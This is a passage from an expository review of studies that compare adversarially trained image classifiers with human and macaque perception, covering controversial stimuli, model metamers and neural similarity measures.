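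They applied the method to nine MNIST models and showed 30 people 720 of the resulting images, along with 100 ordinary digits. When the images were made to split two ordinary classifiers, they usually meant nothing to people, although each network confidently detected a digit. When one of the pair had adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget, traces of a digit appeared, and people tended to see the same digit as the robust model. But a different kind of model best predicted people's judgments. It learned to generate each digit and chose the one that best explained the image.

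On CIFAR-10, a joint energy-based model (JEM) predicted people's answers best. The original JEM had almost no resistance to AutoAttack in Jiang and colleagues' tests, so a model can predict people relatively well on these images without being robust. No model in either experiment fully explained people's answers.

### Robust ImageNet models against each other

Reznik and colleagues applied the method to photograph-like images and to pairs of robust models. They used ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L networks, each with an ℓ∞ training budget of 4/255. A search in pixel space was unsuitable because, with two robust models, it often produces images that people cannot recognise. A classifier learns to separate dogs from ships, not to reject shapeless patterns, so its output for such a pattern is a poor test of its boundary between the two.

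They therefore searched the outputs of BigGAN, which turns a list of random numbers and a class description into a picture.

1. Choose two models f and g, and give them different target classes, such as "lion" for f and "race car" for g.
2. Describe a candidate picture with 130 numbers. Of these, 128 are BigGAN's random input, limited to a typical length, and two set the mixture of the target classes.
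3. Generate 22 candidates and score each by −log f(lion|x) − log g(race car|x). A low score means that both models are confident in their own targets.
4. Shift the distribution of candidates toward the best ones and repeat, for up to 500 rounds.

This evolutionary search needs only the models' outputs, so gradient masking cannot distort its results. It produced three images for each combination of six model pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, or 1,008 in total. All of them contained object-like forms, some easy to name and others strange.

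Sixty people classified the images online with no time limit. Each person saw 168 images, and ten people judged each image. For each image, they chose between the two target classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

On the images made to test each model, ResNet-101 matched 51.3% of people's answers, ConvNeXt-L 50.8%, Swin-L 49.3% and ViT-B 48.6%. Guessing would give 50%. The majority answer of the other nine people predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not simply ambiguous. The models matched only 45.3% to 54.5% of answers when all ten people agreed, and 48.0% to 52.6% when people said they were certain.

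A finer measure compares how strongly a model prefers one class with how confident the person is, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation. The two convolutional networks scored slightly above zero, at 0.10 and 0.15. The other two models' scores were too low to distinguish from zero.

#### What the design forces and what it leaves open

The images guarantee part of this result. Every answer matches exactly one of the two models that made the image, so the four models' scores must average 50% however people answer. But no individual model's score had to be near 50%.

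Reznik and colleagues used a simulation to show that a model that had captured people's categories would have stood out clearly. They treated one model's preferences as those of an average person and drew artificial answers from them, with enough randomness that simulated people disagreed about as often as real people had. They repeated this for each model in turn. The model used to generate the answers matched 85.5% to 87.9% of them, even on the images made to test it, so the other three must average only about 38%.

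The experiment thus shows that none of the four models matches people's judgments much better than the others. It shows less about how well they match people overall. Suppose two models each agreed with people on 99% of a large collection of pictures, but made their mistakes on different pictures. A search for pictures on which the models disagree would return only those mistakes, and if each model made half of them, both would score 50%.

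Images made with other models give a better measure of the general gap between models and people. Each of the four networks, when tested only on images made with the other three, matched 64.6% to 72.0% of people's answers. For 17 other robust ImageNet models from RobustBench, none of which was used to make or select the images, agreement with people ranged from 60.7% to 73.2% and averaged 67.3%. On the same images, pairs of people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, and pairs of the 17 models agreed 67.2% of the time. The models match people's answers clearly more often than chance, but a person who agreed with the others this little would be unusual.

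Even this comparison is somewhat uneven. The search selected images on which robust networks disagree, but nobody can run the same search for people, because it would require access to an individual's brain. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people may also have weaknesses that others don't share. The experiment shows that a considerable gap remained between adversarially trained networks and people, but it included no standard models, so it cannot show whether the training narrowed that gap.

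Among the 17 models, agreement with people did not rise with robust accuracy, clean accuracy or size (correlations between −0.31 and 0.15). A sample this small can reveal only a strong relationship, but the result gives no reason to expect models ranked higher on RobustBench to agree more with people.

### How robust models can share features with people but not boundaries

People usually see the target class when a robust model guides the attack, but when two robust models disagree, people agree with a given one no more than half the time. These results are compatible because the attacks have different objectives. A targeted attack on one model can succeed by adding ears and whiskers, which other robust models and people also use to recognize cats. When the attack tries to make two models disagree, these features push both toward "cat", which helps reach one model's target but hurts the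 other's. The attack therefore has to find changes that affect one model without affecting the other. Nakkiran's non-transferring attack used the same kind of objective, and new networks trained on the resulting images learned almost nothing about the target class.

An artificial example makes this concrete. Suppose a person and three robust models decide between "cat" and "dog" by adding two numbers, and answer "cat" when the sum is positive:

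- The person uses s + a.
- Model 1 uses s + b.
- Model 2 uses s + c.
- Model 3 uses s + d.

All four use the shared feature s, and each also uses a private feature. A targeted attack that follows model 1's gradient raises s and b equally. This raises the person's sum by 1 point for every 2 points it adds to model 1's, so raising the person's sum by the same amount takes twice as large a change. The most efficient way to make model 1 answer "cat" and model 2 answer "dog" is to raise b and lower c. This doesn't change s, so it has no effect on the person, who agrees with each model half the time.

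Model 3 was not used in the search but still shares s with the person. If s, a and d are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the sums for Model 3 and the person have a correlation of 0.5 and the same sign two thirds of the time. These values are close to the measured ones, which are a factor of about two for people and 67.3% for the additional models. The match is partly luck, because the shared and private features need not have equal weight. But the example shows that one modest overlap can produce all three results.

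Reznik and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the images were from a photograph. Adversarial training constrains a model's answers only within a small budget around each training photograph, and doesn't directly determine where the boundary between two classes lies further out. Their images came from a generator, with no starting photograph. The attacks of Gaziv and colleagues also went well beyond the training budget, up to ten times it for the most effective model, but their images stayed close to a photograph compared with the typical distance between two photographs.

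The type of training may matter too. All the models in the 2026 experiment were ℓ∞-trained, while the 2023 experiment relied on ℓ2 training. Gaziv and colleagues found that ℓ∞-trained models were significantly weaker at producing the target class. Santurkar and colleagues had also failed to turn zebras into horses with an ℓ∞-trained classifier. Nobody has yet run the contest between pairs of ℓ2-trained ImageNet models, which would show how much of the mismatch comes from the choice of norm.

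### Pictures that a model treats as the same

A model can also ignore changes that people notice. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues tested this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023) using model metamers, which are images that produce nearly the same activity as a given photograph at some stage of a network. The name comes from colour science, where metamers are different mixtures of light that look identical.

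To make each metamer, researchers started from noise and used gradient descent to match the network's activity for, say, a photograph of a dog. Because each stage of these networks receives only the output of earlier stages, a match at one stage carries through to the later ones, and the network gives both images the same label. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. If the network discards only information that people also ignore, the metamer of a dog should still look like a dog to them.

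For ten standard networks, metamers from early stages looked much like the original photograph. Those from the last stages looked like noise, and people recognised them at close to chance. Networks trained without labels and networks trained to rely less on texture gave similar results. Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognise, while training on random changes of the same size did not. Adding a preference for smooth images to the search on a standard network helped less than adversarial training. These human judgements are further evidence for the difference between standard and adversarially trained networks that Engstrom and colleagues saw when they matched a network's summary of one photograph to that of another.

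Late-stage metamers from robust models were still harder to recognise than ordinary photographs, and greater robustness did not reliably make them easier to recognise. Across a mix of standard and robust networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but most of this came from the difference between the two kinds of network. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and could have been due to chance.

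Part of the reason follows from what robustness means. A robust model gives the same label to images that people cannot tell apart, but this doesn't limit how many other images get that label. Tramèr and colleagues' provably robust MNIST classifier, which kept the same label when digits were redrawn, is an extreme case.

The metamers also support the idea that each network has private features. Other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50, but did better on those from adversarially trained networks. Across network stages, other networks and people largely recognised the same metamers. Adversarial training therefore seems to remove some of a network's private features. Feather and colleagues doubt that individual people have similar private features, because changes to training and design reduced them so much in networks. They cannot rule it out,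 since nobody can make metamers for an individual person.

### Comparisons with the visual cortex

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used a model to design image changes that shifted the activity of chosen sites in macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, in the predicted direction. As with people's answers, a model can find changes that affect brain activity without dividing images into classes the way the brain does.

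Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compared how brains and networks separate classes. For two classes, such as cars and planes, they took the activity of 100 neurons in a macaque and found the direction that best separates the two. Each picture's position along this direction shows how car-like or plane-like the activity it evokes is. They did the same for a network and correlated the two sets of positions within each class. The correlation is high if the cars that evoke the most plane-like activity in the macaque also do so in the network. They corrected for measurement noise by splitting the neurons, or the network's units, into halves.

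There were 3,200 pictures, 400 for each of eight classes, and each showed an object against a natural background.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two monkeys | 0.57 |
| Standard networks and monkeys | 0.29 |
| Robust networks and monkeys | 0.27 |
| Robust networks with each other | 0.69 |

Robust networks were no closer to the monkeys than standard networks, but they strongly resembled one another, even when their architectures differed. Adversarial training therefore seems to lead networks toward a common solution different from the monkeys'. This need not conflict with the 67.2% agreement between robust models in the ImageNet experiment, because Reznik and colleagues used only images on which at least two robust models disagreed. The monkey comparison used only two animals, and the figure for them varied by brain area, from 0.63 in V4, an intermediate area, to 0.41 in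 inferior temporal cortex.

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a general link between Brain-Score results and robust accuracy under AutoAttack across 118 ImageNet models. Brain-Score is a collection of 106 tests of how well a model predicts neural recordings, matches human behaviour or copes with difficult images. Average similarity to neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the smallest perturbation limit and had no statistically significant link at the larger ones.

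A few tests predicted robustness much better, mainly those on texture and shape. Some of these use pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, and measure how often the model answers by shape. Many of the 106 tests could correlate with robustness by chance, so the clustering around texture and shape is more convincing than any single correlation. The attack budgets were small, between 0.25/255 and 1/255, so that the less robust models would still differ from one another. The results are therefore more informative about differences among fragile models than about the models at the top of RobustBench.

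Hoak and colleagues left out seven models whose first layers imitate the primary visual cortex, because they could not run AutoAttack on them. They suspect that gradient masking had made such models look more robust than they are. Feather and colleagues had compared the metamers of one such network with those of a network designed to avoid artefacts when it shrinks an image. The two networks seemed equally robust, but people recognised the second network's metamers far more easily. If masking inflated the first network's robustness, this comparison is weaker evidence that equally robust models can differ so much in what they ignore.
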